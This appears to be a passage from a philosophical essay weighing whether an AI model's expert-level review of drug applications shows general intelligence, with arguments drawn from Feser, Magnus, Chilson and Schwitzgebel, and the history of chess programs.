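Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body, since people would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and likewise a brain in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. They therefore see the demand for a body as an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. Conner replies that Hawking did have a body and acted on his own initiative. He also thinks the serious case for a body is that any intelligent system, human or not, needs feedback from its environment so that it can adapt. A model that runs a statistical analysis, gets an error message and corrects its code receives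 feedback, but only about what happens inside a computer.

Maudlin's point about origins also applies to the alien. People would take its radio messages as signs of intelligence partly because they would assume the sender had evolved, somewhat as humans did. If they learned the messages came from an enormous table, they would probably change their minds.

Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, accuses Chen and colleagues of changing their definition halfway through. They first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien on the radio may be intelligent but doesn't have general intelligence by that definition. They then dismiss the need for a body as anthropocentric, although they introduced the human standard themselves.

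They could answer that the human standard was only a starting point, and that an alien without limbs could have the breadth and depth their refined definition requires. But then the definition depends almost entirely on what counts as "sufficient", and the main guide to that is the human case. They could instead answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but then somebody has to justify the list of cognitive tasks, and a list that contained only what language models do well would be suspect. Story's charge doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that the definition is less settled than the confident conclusion suggests.

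A human reviewer also has something to lose if the drug is dangerous. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that people consider stakes and responsibility when they judge, whereas models optimize for plausible language. A reviewer who would have to answer for a patient's death probably does read the safety tables more carefully. But that reflects effort and caution more than ability. A retired reviewer who reads an application out of curiosity has no stake in it but is as intelligent as before. If a model makes careless mistakes because it has nothing at stake, evaluators will find them in its reviews.

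### Doubts about the definition and the question

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Edward Feser (2026) rejects the argument in *Nature* at almost every step. The argument defines intelligence by the cognitive tasks a system can do, which he calls circular because "cognitive" tasks are presumably the ones that take intelligence. He also calls the definition too broad to tell intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal is too broad to tell gold from pyrite. Finally, he says it confuses intelligence with its results, such as mathematics and language. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

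Feser also denies that the dispute is about the best explanation of the evidence. We know the magicians Penn and Teller are only doing tricks because their methods couldn't produce real magic, however good the show, and not because tricks best explain what we see. Feser thinks the same reasoning applies to AI, since a computer responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better output is only a more convincing simulation.

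The comparison with gold points to a real gap in the definition, but chemists can test whether something is gold or pyrite, and there is no agreed equivalent for intelligence. Feser's account would provide such a test if an observer could tell from a system's behaviour whether it forms concepts and reasons logically. The dispute would then be about evidence after all. If no behaviour could show this, his view is compatible with a model that reviews drugs better than any human. Two readers of his blog raised this problem, one by asking whether there was any specific task that computers would never be able to do because they lack intelligence.

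The comparison with magic is weaker than it seems. Magicians know how their tricks work because they designed them, but developers design only a model's training, not the internal procedures that result. Trying to make an imitation also doesn't guarantee that the result is one. Someone who tries to make a fake diamond from carbon, and gets the pressure and temperature right, will end up with a real diamond. Feser's post doesn't address another question from his readers, which is how people come to understand meaning, given that children also learn language from physical signals such as sounds and gestures.

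The philosopher P.D. Magnus objects more to the question than to the argument. In *Turing cycles* (2026), he notices a slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that people often use to mean superintelligence and that evokes robots such as C-3PO. He also doubts that human-level intelligence is a single thing. He argues that it is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

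Magnus may be right about this, but the abilities in a grab bag can still be correlated. Models' benchmark scores are strongly correlated, although shared training data and developers' spending may explain much of that. If the abilities are correlated, a model that reviews drugs well is likely to do other work well too, and "general intelligence" is a reasonable name for the pattern. Otherwise, a drug company would learn more by asking which jobs the model can do.

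### What "non-human" adds

People who argue from expert review to general intelligence usually say that the intelligence is of a non-human kind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) develops this idea in detail. It calls an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and "strange" if it doesn't. A system can be outwardly strange, with an unfamiliar pattern of successes and failures. It can also be inwardly strange, with mechanisms unlike ours, even if its behaviour looks ordinary.

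Image-recognition programs sometimes make absurd mistakes after someone has altered a picture in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that are invisible to people. This finding explains the mistakes and shows a specific difference between the programs' process and human vision. Critics took the mistakes as proof that the programs understood nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

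A claim about AI reviewers can be just as definite. For example, models may be better than people at checking every figure but worse at recognising what a field leaves unsaid. The scientists who judged AI criticisms of journal papers reported something like this. A test of the claim would have to use a field that nobody has examined yet, such as bridge safety. If the claim is right, a model reviewing bridge safety reports will catch arithmetic errors that engineers miss, but also complain about omissions that every bridge engineer considers normal.

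If people call a model's intelligence "non-human" whenever it fails, they protect the claim that it is intelligent from contrary evidence. They can excuse a model this way for misreading a simple table or for repeating a mistake that the user corrected yesterday. Feser argues that someone could also defend a stone's intelligence by saying that general intelligence needn't resemble ours. Excluding the stone requires a limit on how far something can depart from the human pattern and still count as intelligent, and Feser finds no such limit in the *Nature* comment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel set one by defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, which excludes a stone because it doesn't use information to achieve anything.

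However, their view does little to support the argument from expert review. If abilities can come in unfamiliar combinations, neither a model's failure at an easy task nor its success at a hard one proves much. They say explicitly that an excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, can't justify conclusions about a system's other abilities. An employer can infer a lot from a person's skill at drug review because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, but less can be inferred from a model's reviews the less its intelligence resembles a human's.

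Failure to transfer skills to new kinds of work would count against the claim that a model has "general but non-human" intelligence, if the claim's defender hadn't predicted that failure. Suppose a defender names 20 unfamiliar kinds of written work, marks five as probable weak spots and predicts success on the other 15. The model gets the documents, tools and background information that a capable newcomer would get. If it fails on most of the 15, or succeeds only after people have designed a special procedure for each, that is strong evidence against the claim, however good the model's drug reviews are. Failures on the five marked tasks would not count against it. The numbers are arbitrary, but the defender has to choose them before seeing the results.

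Sensitivity to superficial details would also count against the claim that a model has general intelligence. If its objections to a drug changed when somebody renamed the drug or reordered the document's sections, the model would be responding to names and layout, and intelligence that depends on such details is not general, whether in a human or a machine.

### Chess programs, calculators and drug reviewers

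The argument from expert review starts from the premise that a person needs general intelligence to write a good review. The history of chess suggests that this may not hold for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount that people once saw mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, then decided it was insufficient once machines had achieved it. AI enthusiasts often call this moving the goalposts, but people may also have discovered that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Chollet argued that skill at chess is a safe sign of general intelligence only in people, and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, showed that a machine could achieve that skill by other means.

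Nobody could have learned this from the quality of Deep Blue's moves, which were as good as a champion's. People knew that it was narrow because it couldn't do anything else, and because its designers could explain how it searched through huge numbers of positions. The calculator is an even simpler case. Chen and colleagues themselves deny that it has general intelligence, so on their account too, matching or beating experts at one task isn't enough. (Feser denies that calculators and chess programs have any intelligence at all, even of a narrow kind.)

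A language model that reviews drug applications differs from Deep Blue in two ways. It can also draft contracts, debug programs and referee economics papers, though not all equally well, and nobody can explain its reviews as fully as IBM's engineers could explain a chess move. Comparing the model to a chess program is therefore a poor argument that it is narrow. But the evidence that it is broad is its work on those other tasks, not its drug reviews.

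This leaves a gap in the step that rules out simpler explanations. That step covers retrieval, generic criticism and luck, but a system might also have a real skill that is specific to reviewing. It would have learned the typical flaws of thousands of drug applications and could identify them accurately in new ones, but it would be useless for anything else, as Deep Blue was for anything but chess. It would still pass all three checks, because its critiques would be specific and reliable and it would need no access to the answers.

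How much a good review raises the probability of general intelligence depends on how easily a narrow system could write one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a generally intelligent system has a 90% chance of matching the experts, and a narrow system that developers have prepared for reviewing has a 30% chance. After seeing a match, someone who thought general intelligence was 50% likely should raise that to 75%, and someone who thought it was 10% likely should raise that to 25%. For a human reviewer with only narrow skills, the chance of a match is close to zero, because nobody learns to review drugs without learning to read, argue and do statistics. The same review can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence about a person and only moderate evidence about a model.

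Developers could replace the invented 30% with a better estimate by trying to build the narrow reviewer. The two legally trained models scored low on the EU AI Act, which suggests that this would be hard, though both models were fairly small. If narrow systems keep falling short while general ones match the experts, we will have good reason to think that expert review takes general intelligence in machines as well as in people. But if a model trained on little besides drug applications and refusal letters matched the experts and could do nothing else, the premise would be false for machines, and a perfect record at drug review would be no better evidence of general intelligence than a perfect record at chess.
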